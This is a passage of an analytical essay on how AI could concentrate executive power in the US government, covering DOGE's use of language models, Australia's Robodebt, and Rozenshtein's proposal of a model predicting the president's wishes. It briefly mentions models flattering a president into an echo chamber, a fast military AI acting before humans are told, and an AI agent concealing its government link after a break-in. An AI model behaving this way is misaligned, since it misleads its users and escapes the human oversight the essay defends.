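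Procedural rules also slow leaders down. To make a regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the significant ones and give reasons that will hold up in court, which can take years. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators impose such steps on purpose. Congress cannot watch every agency, but if agencies must announce their plans early, the people who stand to lose will warn legislators. Some of the red tape that frustrates a president therefore exists to help Congress with its own principal-agent problem.

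An AI system has no career to protect and no reason to wait for the next election, but using one wouldn't necessarily make a leader better informed. A minister who can't tell whether an official's estimate is honest may be no better at judging whether a model's estimate is right.

### An obstacle and a safeguard

People who want to speed up government have a democratic argument as well as a practical one. Voters choose a government to do things, and if unelected officials can delay its plans until it leaves office, votes count for less. Delays also hurt people who have no part in political disputes and gain nothing from slow government, such as veterans waiting for disability benefits. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained a March 2025 email in which a senior official at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) described more than two million disability claims a year and an average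 wait of 130 days. A small pilot had brought 3 percent of recent claims under 30 days, and the department wanted to reach 30 percent and then go further.

The case against automation rests on episodes in which officials did not carry out improper requests. In September 1972, Richard Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred people connected with Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. If software had chosen whom to audit, someone in the White House with access to it might have been able to start the investigations without the cooperation of any tax official.

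Walters and Shultz were Nixon's own appointees, so job security does not explain why they refused. More importantly, the request had to pass through people who would have to answer for it. Officials with secure jobs can also be dangerous. J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation and its predecessor for 48 years, collected damaging files on politicians and had his agents harass Martin Luther King, and no president dared to remove him. For anyone who values liberty as non-domination, an official like Hoover is another unchecked power.

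Weber thought that in such conflicts an official should object to an order he thinks wrong and then, if his superior insists, carry it out as though he agreed with it. This gives the elected leader the last word, but it forces a pause before the order is carried out and ensures that someone witnesses it. The rule works badly when the order is illegal, though even then it helps to have a witness who can testify later.

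### What US agencies have put into use

The best public record of how the federal government uses AI is its own annual inventory. The Office of Management and Budget, in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), told agencies to list every use that was in development, on trial, in operation or retired. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The combined list, published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries.

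That number is a poor measure of how much of the government runs on AI. Several outlets, including Global Government Forum, in *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), reported that 1,818 of the uses were deployed or in pilot. This is probably too high. AI Analytics, in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, recounted the uses from the government's data file and found 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilot, or 1,480 in total. Another 1,479 had not yet reached deployment, and agencies had retired 314. The remaining 338 entries had no stage listed, and the count reaches 1,818 only if all of them are treated as deployed or in pilot.

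The growth rate is equally uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105 percent in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70 percent, because they start from different totals for 2024. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to fuller reporting rather than any great change in what it does. Without NASA, the government's total would still have risen by about 1,000 entries.

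Much of the list is office work, science and computer maintenance, but some entries come close to decisions about individuals. Sanders and Schneier (2026) picked out several in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. The Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict which new inmates will misbehave, and the VA is developing one that would listen to calls to its crisis line and estimate the risk of suicide. Customs officers already use machine translation when no interpreter is available. An office at the Department of Health and Human Services that funds services for children and families uses tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity. Sanders and Schneier concede that the dispute over this last example is mainly about the policy, since agencies are supposed to follow executive orders.

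Agencies labelled 445 AI uses "high-impact", which requires them to test the system, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Only 16 of the 445 entries report an established appeal process, and 317 leave the field blank, though an appeal process may still exist in those cases. The label also leaves out systems whose output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when software informs a person who then decides. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) identified 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

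Ordinary chatbots have spread much faster than these specialised systems. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the budget office, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Ueland also suggested using AI to check that agencies' work matches "presidential direction and presidential intent". This would let a president monitor two million civil servants cheaply, even without a model trained on the president's preferences.

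### What DOGE did with language models

Brookings points out that the inventory does not account for AI that DOGE deployed. Evidence on DOGE's use of AI therefore comes from journalists, leaked documents and court records, and is much stronger for some uses than for others.

In February 2025 federal employees received a message telling them to list about five things they had done that week. Three people with knowledge of the system told NBC that a language model, which they did not name, would read the replies and judge whether each job was essential, according to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. Even several agencies run by close Trump allies, including the FBI, told their staff not to answer.

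There is better evidence that DOGE used AI for routine work. Wired reported in May 2025, from documents it had seen, that DOGE staff at the government's personnel office had used Llama 2, an older Meta model, to sort replies to an earlier email offering employees a paid exit. Reuters also reported that DOGE was using AI to search staff messages at the Environmental Protection Agency for hostility to Trump. But Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025) notes that this report relied on unnamed sources. The agency denied using AI for personnel decisions, according to ZME Science's *Federal workers say they're being watched by AI*.

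DOGE also sped up the release of GSAi, a chatbot that ran on models from Anthropic and Meta. About 1,500 employees of the agency that manages federal property and purchasing got it for tasks such as drafting emails. Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE* reports that the project started under Joe Biden.

ProPublica obtained the code for one tool. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who spent nearly two months at DOGE, wrote a script to find contracts that the VA could cancel, and labelled these contracts "munchable". He used an older general-purpose model because the VA already had a contract for it, and the script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, a few pages. He instructed the model to spare anything that directly supported patient care, but did not explain what patient care requires. The model flagged internet service and, after failing to extract any information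 about the contract, the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. Lavingia admitted mistakes and said he knew other people would check the list before anyone cancelled anything.

In the best-documented case, the checks failed until a court stepped in. The American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), a court filing, describes how senior DOGE members hired Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh soon after Trump's inauguration. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. According to SDNY Blog, DOGE officials had given ChatGPT brief descriptions of grants and used it to produce reasons for linking them to diversity programmes. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled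 that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The court ordered the grants restored, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). This use of ChatGPT resembled the "manufacturing excuses" that Salvaggio warned about, because the officials had already decided what kind of grant they wanted to cancel.

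### AI and the writing of regulations

DOGE's largest plan was to cut federal regulations. A July 2025 presentation obtained by the Washington Post described a tool that would go through roughly 200,000 of them and mark about half for deletion by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. Agency staff would review the list. The presentation named the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as one place where the tool had already written deregulatory documents, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. Thubron, in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, relayed reports that the tool had misunderstood statutes in early use. By the anniversary in January 2026, far fewer than half of the rules had been repealed. Repealing a regulation usually requires the same notice, comments and reasons as writing one, so it takes much longer than listing rules to delete.

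The Department of Transportation has tried to speed up those steps too. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft a proposed rule, ProPublica reported from agency records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The sample document from the demonstration appeared to lack the rule's legal text. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that had not yet been published. One senior technology official elsewhere in the administration called the department's claim to be leading "very much a marketing thing", and a second also doubted it.

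*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) sensibly proposes avoiding AI wherever checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. A government lawyer can check whether a draft rule fits one court decision, but checking a model's conclusion that the rule fits every relevant decision would mean doing all the research again. The same problem may arise with thousands of public comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency overlooked an important comment. On this view, the number of people available to check should determine how much AI an agency uses. The Department of Transportation was increasing its use of AI while losing staff, with a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers.

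### Robodebt

Australia's government has already automated a decision and removed the people who checked it. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used only arithmetic and no AI.

The welfare agency had long compared what benefit claimants told it about their earnings with the annual figures held by the tax office. When the two disagreed, an officer looked into the case and could ask the employer for payslips. The agency handled about 20,000 such cases a year. After a pilot in 2015, the government let software compare the figures and send the letters, and by late 2016 it was sending as many as 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to prove the agency wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

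Suppose, for example, that a benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above $100 in that fortnight. Mia has no work for the first half of the year and correctly receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $6,500. Then she finds a job at $1,600 a fortnight and stops claiming. The software spreads her income for the year, 13 × $1,600 = $20,800, over all 26 fortnights, which gives $800 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150. The software calculates that she should have received 13 × $150 = $1,950 and bills her for the other $4,550, although she owes nothing.

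Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't, because they move in and out of casual work. Australian law also based the payment on earnings in each fortnight, so an annual average could not by itself prove a debt.

Officials knew this before the scheme began. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet the following year omitted the problem. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income did not establish a debt. By not appealing, the government avoided a public ruling that would have bound it in other cases, and it kept sending letters. Front-line staff also objected, and one, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department. The government stopped relying on averages only in November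 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case.

The court later said that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which Morrison rejects. According to the commission, the scheme had cost over A$500 million more than it saved. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated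 decisions, with explanations in plain language, a route to review and algorithms open to outside experts.

Robodebt casts doubt on human officials as a reliable safeguard, because senior people ignored lawyers' warnings and staff complaints for years. But the officers who used to examine each case had been catching the same error that the software repeated, because they could see it from a single payslip. The software worked as designed, carrying out a bad instruction hundreds of thousands of times without anyone having to look at a particular claimant and decide that she owed the money.

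### Does AI make the bureaucracy harder to change?

Some conservatives think Trump is strengthening the bureaucracy he promised to cut. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* sums up their worry, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute has warned that AI could become "the operating system" of a more entrenched administrative state. Software can't be fired or feel ashamed, as an official who makes cruel decisions might. Once an agency has lost the people who knew how to do the work by hand, it can't easily switch the software off. Older computer systems offer some support for this, since the US tax service still keeps its main taxpayer records on a system from the 1960s after decades of attempts to replace it.

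Schneier and Sanders, in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, expect the reverse, because a leader can rewrite a model's instructions with almost no effort. The VA script supports this. Lavingia said that part of its prompt probably dated from when a DOGE colleague found an earlier version not aggressive enough, and a few added lines of English changed how the model treated thousands of contracts. No one had to retrain an office or win over a union. Government AI has also not been permanent so far. Agencies had retired about 9 percent of the uses in the inventory, and the administration ordered them to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

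These two predictions are compatible, because one is about whether the bureaucracy survives and the other is about who directs it. A century ago, Weber argued that nobody could do without human officials and that they would serve whoever held the top posts. AI could strengthen both tendencies. A government might depend so heavily on its software that no successor could remove it, while anyone able to change its instructions could redirect it in an afternoon. That combination threatens liberty as non-domination more than a bureaucracy that merely resists change.

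Control through automation would still be clumsy at present. DOGE did not want to stop maintaining ceiling lifts, but the model had only the first few pages of a contract and a vague instruction. A nurse or a purchasing officer would have known what the lifts were for. Leaders who replaced such people with more obedient models would lose that knowledge, so they would often not get what they wanted.

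### Is adoption too slow to matter?

The main reason for calm comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades. That would give institutions time to adjust. Building useful products on a capable model takes longer than inventing the model, they argue, and changing how organisations work takes longer still. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences.

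The federal inventory mostly supports them. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known stage were still in pilot or earlier. Agencies have to start planning a budget a year and a half before the money arrives, and a model can be out of date by then. They had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise since the start of 2025. Brookings suggests that DOGE may even have slowed adoption, since employees who associate AI with layoffs have little reason to welcome it. Governments also need procedures for acting on what the software finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a fraud-detection system that correctly identified sham firms, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no procedure for following up.

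Some evidence points the other way. The number of reported uses has risen fivefold since 2023, and chatbots spread to tens of thousands of employees in about a year. The inventory describes 2025, and models have improved greatly since. A few governments have gone further on paper. Albania has an AI "minister", and the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI draft laws.

The objection's bigger weakness is that slow adoption depends on somebody insisting that the system work. The people who insist on this are mostly lawyers, auditors, experienced staff and judges, who are a large part of the friction that leaders want to remove. DOGE did not need a reliable model to cancel 1,400 grants, because the model only had to produce plausible reasons, and Robodebt's calculations needed only division. Running a benefits system well with AI may take as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but leaders can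 use AI to refuse claims, cut funding or accuse people as soon as they stop caring about errors. In the humanities case, the court took more than a year to put things right.

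## How AI could give one leader control over the whole executive

A president who replaced reluctant officials with AI would still need legal authority for what the AI did. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thinks American presidents mostly have that authority already. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), he argues that the size of the job has limited presidents more than the Constitution has, because one person cannot read what nearly three million employees write or follow what 400 agencies do. AI could remove that limit, he says, without being much better than it was in 2025.

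He describes five ways this could happen. Emergencies could last indefinitely, and the government could punish every offence, dominate public debate, and act in secret at great speed. A model that stands in for the president's judgement in every office would then put all this power under one person's direction. Some of these steps are much better supported than others, and the Supreme Court has since changed the law on two of them.

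### Emergencies that never end

Presidents claim some emergency powers directly from the Constitution, as Abraham Lincoln did when he blockaded Southern ports and spent money Congress had not approved. Others come from statutes, such as the wartime trade law that Franklin Roosevelt used to close every bank in the country in March 1933. Courts usually defer to the president. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade, the internment of Japanese Americans and Donald Trump's first-term travel ban, though it struck down Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

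According to Rozenshtein, the main safeguard was that emergencies ended. AI lets hostile states constantly look for weaknesses and attack, so the danger may never clearly pass. Suppose a foreign government uses AI to attack American power stations, banks or water plants. Within hours, the president orders AI systems to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack ends after two days, but the monitoring continues, and the president's own AI may decide what counts as the next emergency.

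Emergencies have lasted longer than this account suggests, some of them for decades, and few Americans notice them because most impose sanctions on foreigners. How much a president can do during an emergency matters more than how long it lasts. Rozenshtein cited Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of this power, but four months after the lecture, the Supreme Court ruled against them (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). If a president used a statute to screen every bank transfer, the courts would probably read it just as closely.

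Better evidence supports the idea that surveillance outlasts the crisis that led to it. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after a contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed it to the press.

Officials may use emergency powers before any attack happens. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of an AI catastrophe could make such powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. If so, the people most worried about dangerous AI could help give more power to whoever governs it. Trump declared a national emergency to protect the power grid in August 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

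### Punishing every breach

Most offences go unpunished because police and prosecutors can't pursue them all. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court left decisions not to enforce a rule largely to the agencies, because their budgets are limited and they have to choose how to spend them. Under the Constitution, the president must also "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". If AI could detect every breach, Rozenshtein expects a president to argue that this duty permits or even requires total enforcement. People penalised this way might not be able to defend themselves by appealing to equal treatment, because a machine that penalises everyone alike is more consistent than a police officer.

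Legislatures set penalties knowing that most offenders won't be caught. Suppose the fine for rolling through a stop sign is $500 and the police catch one offence in a hundred. The expected penalty, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is 0.01 × $500 = $5. If cameras catch every offence, it rises to $500, a hundredfold increase that no legislature voted for. A town with 10,000 such offences a month would collect $5 million instead of $50,000 if nobody changed their driving. People would change, but even if 95 percent of the offences stopped, the other 500 would bring in $250,000.

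The legislature could restore the old expected penalty by cutting the fine to $5. But that takes a new law, which legislators who liked the harsher punishment could block.

Software can make an offence impossible, not just detect it. Tesla's 2022 recall used a software update to stop nearly 54,000 cars from making rolling stops, so the regulator never had to catch a driver. In its recall filing, Tesla describes the rolling stops as a feature it had built on purpose, which let a car cross a clear junction at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Bullock and colleagues instead explain them as a habit the software had learned from human drivers. Tesla's account makes the case a better example of perfect enforcement, because a company can delete a feature.

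Detecting an offence often takes much less work than acting on it. The securities industry's own regulator, FINRA, uses software to monitor 600 billion transactions a day, according to Rozenshtein, yet it brings only about 500 disciplinary cases a year. He also imagines an AI system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and sends immigration officers after all of them. There would be far too few officers, detention beds and judges to handle them all, since US immigration courts already had more than three million cases waiting in 2025. Total enforcement is more plausible where the penalty needs no further human work, such as taking a fine directly from a bank account or stopping a benefit payment.

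Automated enforcement may also start with the people whose cases are easiest to process. Bullock and colleagues point out that the US tax service automatically opens audits of low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for its software to handle. Black single mothers face more audits as a result. Bullock and colleagues hope that better AI would overlook trivial discrepancies and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

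A leader might prefer selective enforcement to perfect enforcement, because his friends and donors break rules too. AI could record every breach while he chose which ones to punish. He could then find a genuine offence by almost any opponent, and American courts rarely accept claims of selective prosecution. This would threaten liberty as non-domination more than punishing every breach would, because people's safety would depend on staying in the leader's favour.

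### Flooding public debate

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to censor others, but not what the government itself says. The Supreme Court has applied this principle to monuments in public parks and designs on licence plates. Until AI could do the writing, a president who wanted to send every voter a different message would have needed an impossible number of writers.

Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027. A White House AI system tells a worried parent in Ohio that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, citing invented local crime figures. It sends her neighbour, a law student, messages about a partisan witch hunt instead. The system tests which messages work, persuades social media companies to bury news of the hearings, and posts so much that critics go unheard. Rozenshtein compares it to software from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which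 leaked company documents describe as monitoring millions of posts a day and writing personalised replies. He says the Chinese government has used the software against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan.

This is the least convincing of his five mechanisms. AI makes writing easier for the president's opponents too, so many messages from all sides will compete for readers' limited attention. Tailoring messages to each reader may not help much. In a 2024 experiment with more than 8,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but that tailoring them didn't make them measurably more so. Newer models might do better.

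The law is also stricter than Rozenshtein suggests. Officials may ask a platform to bury a story, but in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that they may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Congress also forbids agencies to spend money on propaganda it has not authorised, although that ban is weak. In 2004 Congress's auditors found that health officials had broken the ban by sending television stations ready-made news reports that hid the government's role, but the Bush administration rejected their reading of the law.

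### Secrecy and speed

Courts and Congress defer to the president most on national security, where he commands the armed forces and controls what stays secret. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for an AI system whose reasoning nobody can explain, used in a classified programme that few people are allowed to see. A senator with clearance might therefore be able to find out what the system did but not why it did it.

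The speed of AI systems makes this worse. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a foreign AI system probes the controls of the East Coast's power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military system detects this within 30 milliseconds, calculates a 99.7 percent chance that it is preparation for an attack, and rules out milder responses as inadequate. Within three minutes, it has shut down the other country's air defences and disrupted its power grids, under permissions approved in advance. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and the leaders of Congress when CNN reports it.

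But the president in this story has less control than she would have had over human officers, who would have woken her. Power has gone to the AI system, or to whoever wrote its permissions, so the story doesn't support the argument that presidential control is growing. Secrecy is more useful to a president in slower work, such as choosing whom to put under surveillance, because there is time to give orders and outsiders can't check them.

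Congress can't review a decision that takes 30 milliseconds, but it can ask beforehand to see the permissions that allow such decisions. It has also required the Pentagon to report sensitive cyber operations to congressional committees within 48 hours.

### Whom the president can fire

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President of the United States of America". Supporters of unitary executive theory take this to mean that the president alone holds all of that power and must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. The Constitution does not mention firing officials, so supporters infer the president's power to fire them, partly from a 1789 debate in which the first Congress accepted that the president could remove department heads.

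The Supreme Court has changed its mind more than once about whether Congress can limit the president's power to fire officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) it held that Woodrow Wilson could fire the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it ruled against Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The Court said Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal because their work resembled that of a legislature or a court. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it upheld similar protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, and only Antonin Scalia dissented. By *Seila Law* (2020) most of the justices had adopted Scalia's view. They struck down the job protection of the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and stressed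 that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation.

Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that he could do so, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. Members of dozens of similar commissions have probably lost their protection from being fired without cause too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Some of these agencies deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe toys, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

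The Court made an exception the same day for the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. In *Trump v. Cook* it held by five votes to four that a president needs a substantial reason to fire a Reserve governor and must first give the governor notice and a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far.

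*Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants. Congress could respond by taking back powers it gave to agencies it expected to be independent, or by requiring votes from members of both parties before a commission acts. But as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out, a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his power, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

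Firing officials is a crude way to control them, because a president first has to notice what they are doing. Rozenshtein's most original argument is that the Supreme Court has been giving presidents a right to control the executive that they had no practical way to use before AI.

### A model of the president's mind

To control the whole executive branch, a president could use a language model that predicts what he wants, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT". Engineers would train it on his speeches, executive orders, social media posts and the statements he issues when signing bills, giving more weight to recent material. Agencies would then run their memos, agendas and recommendations through it, and it would flag anything that seemed to conflict with his priorities.

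Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who loves detail can follow only 20 or 30 issues, so officials settle the rest. An AI model could give the president's likely view on all of them. For instance, it might judge a rule on wetlands permits by his energy policy, or guidance on organic food labels by his plans for farming. To keep the model accurate, an aide would regularly show him a sample of its decisions, ask whether he agreed, and use his answers to correct it.

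The model could also decide individual cases, such as tax assessments and benefit claims, which make up nearly all of the executive's work by volume. Rozenshtein thinks it would be fairly easy to build a model that scored every asylum application. One president could set it to refuse everybody, and the next could set it to be as generous as possible.

The president's corrections would be less reliable than they sound. Suppose agencies put 50,000 decisions a week through the model, it misjudges his wishes in 2 percent of them, and he reviews 20 at random. The model would make about 1,000 mistakes a week, but in about two weeks out of three he would see none of them (0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 percent). Over a year he would see about 20 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate roughly but too few to show which subjects the model gets wrong. An aide could pick out the doubtful cases instead, but that aide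 would then have great influence over how the model understood the president.

A more basic difficulty is that predicting what someone would say isn't the same as doing what he wants. Presidents say things to win votes or to frighten an opponent, and they change their minds when they hear a good argument. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 interview with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith raised the example of American forces attacking a boat they suspected of smuggling drugs from Venezuela, and then attacking it a second time. Trump said afterwards that he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it, because he likes to look tough, as long as it caused him no trouble. It is hard to say which of these answers a model should learn, and a larger collection of speeches would not settle it.

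A sensible design would follow the president's latest orders, and act on a prediction of what he would decide only where he had given none. But he would have given instructions on very few of the questions the system faced, so most of what agencies did in his name would be based on guesses.

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once led the Justice Department office that advises presidents on the law, also asked what would happen to deliberation. When agencies argue with each other, they sometimes turn up facts that change the president's mind, and a model of his existing opinions can't do that by itself. Rozenshtein was not sure that deliberation needs humans. His main reply was that the model only has to be better than the present system. Career officials already guess what the president wants, and some ignore it. The model would be most useful in remote parts of the government where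 no political appointee is paying attention, and least useful in the White House.

Rozenshtein also retreated somewhat from the lecture. Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build such a system within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agreed that it could not build the all-embracing version. He said that for the lawyers he is addressing, a president with 10 percent more power would already be "a massively big deal". An increase of that size is much easier to believe than a government that acts entirely as one leader wants. At the time, he described agents that could work alone for up to fifteen minutes. The best ones now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

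Existing law would also be an obstacle. An official deciding on a wetlands permit has to apply the tests Congress wrote, and a court can overturn a refusal based on something else. No statute lets her refuse a permit because a model predicts that the president would. The more likely danger is that she follows the model and then uses it to write reasons that sound lawful, much as DOGE's staff used ChatGPT to justify cancelling humanities grants.

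### Information for the Oval Office

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the greater danger is a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from all the agencies. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he argues that a president would gain more from such a model than from spreading copies of his opinions through the agencies. He imagines the president consulting a central program connected to separate AI agents for areas such as defence, diplomacy and finance, each with access to secret and public data. DiNapoli suggests that AI could have improved the intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island, and then advised John F. Kennedy on how to respond.

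Such a model would reduce the advantage in knowledge that Weber thought officials have over their political masters. The head of the permit office would find it harder to pad his budget if the minister's AI could read his accounts. A single office could also adopt it without changing how millions of people work, so it may well arrive sooner than Rozenshtein's.

Few rules would restrain this use of AI. Most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. DiNapoli finds some exceptions. The Constitution would still protect Americans from unreasonable searches, and a law on presidential records might require the White House to keep the model's answers. Congress could also refuse to fund a system that didn't keep them. The president may be unable to hand some duties over to AI, since the Justice Department's lawyers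 have concluded that only the president can decide whether to approve a bill.

Better information doesn't make officials carry out orders, though, and Truman expected Eisenhower to be frustrated when they didn't. The two models would be more powerful together, because a president could use one to find out what an office was doing and the other to redirect it. Using both might also mislead him. Language models tend to give users the answers they want, which DiNapoli warns could create an echo chamber at the top of the government. A president would find flattery harder to recognise if it came with evidence from every agency.

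### Would tighter control be more democratic?

The majority in *Slaughter* defended presidential control on democratic grounds. When officials answer to the president and he answers to the public, voters know "whom to thank" or blame for the results. Goldsmith made a similar point to Rozenshtein, saying that because the president is elected and the bureaucracy isn't, it was hard to see why greater control should count as dictatorship if AI kept within the law. On this view, a model that applied the president's preferences to millions of small decisions would make the government more democratic.

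Rozenshtein sees this as a reason to doubt unitary executive theory. He asks people to imagine a president they oppose using the same machine. He also suggests that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may reflect what the public wants better than one person can. The second argument is stronger, because voters also elect Congress. An official who grants a permit because a statute entitles the applicant to it is carrying out a democratic decision. If a model pushes her towards the president's view, it shifts power from Congress to the president.

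Elections are also a poor way to supervise millions of decisions. Americans vote for a president every four years and can't vote separately on his policies on asylum and organic labels. They can't vote out a second-term president, because he isn't allowed to run again. A president could also blame the model for the result in a case he had never considered, which would blur the clear responsibility that the Court values.

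Still, an official has no democratic right to obstruct a lawful policy because she dislikes it. Where Congress has left a choice to the executive, the president has a better claim than she does to make it, and using software to tell her what he had decided would be an improvement. But a president could use the same software to influence choices that Congress did not leave to him.

### What goes when the people go

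Rozenshtein returned to the subject in May 2026 with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter in the Lawfare agenda on AI in the executive branch. They focus more on what would be missing if AI agents replaced the people who carry out a president's orders than on what the president could do.

Federal employees can refuse an illegal order. The law protects them from punishment for refusing, and those who comply may face prosecution under a later president. People also refuse some orders out of conscience. The authors expect agencies to make their AI as obedient as possible unless a law stops them. Rozenshtein would like AI that refuses illegal orders, though he admits that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

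Human employees also leak secrets. Journalists and Congress learned from insiders about the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and about the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A government will build its AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may give those systems the most controversial work.

Officials take time to carry out orders, which gives judges time to step in, as one did over the layoffs during the 2025 shutdown. An AI system might cancel thousands of visas or payments in a night. The people affected could only sue afterwards, and damages from the federal government are hard to win. Victims of a covert operation might not know whom to sue. Police caught the Watergate burglars inside the Democratic Party's offices in 1972, but an AI agent that broke into a politician's email could hide its link to the government.

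Human subordinates have often failed as a safeguard against illegal orders. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, and most of the men ordered to kill them obeyed. But a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. Another soldier, Ron Ridenhour, heard about the massacre from men who had been there and wrote to members of Congress a year later. In a large group of people, there is a fair chance that somebody will resist or report a crime like this. Copies of one AI model are much more alike, so if one accepts an illegal order, the others probably will too.

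Software can keep an exact record of every instruction it receives, which could be better evidence than a person's testimony. But the record is of little use if the president controls it and can keep it from Congress and the courts.

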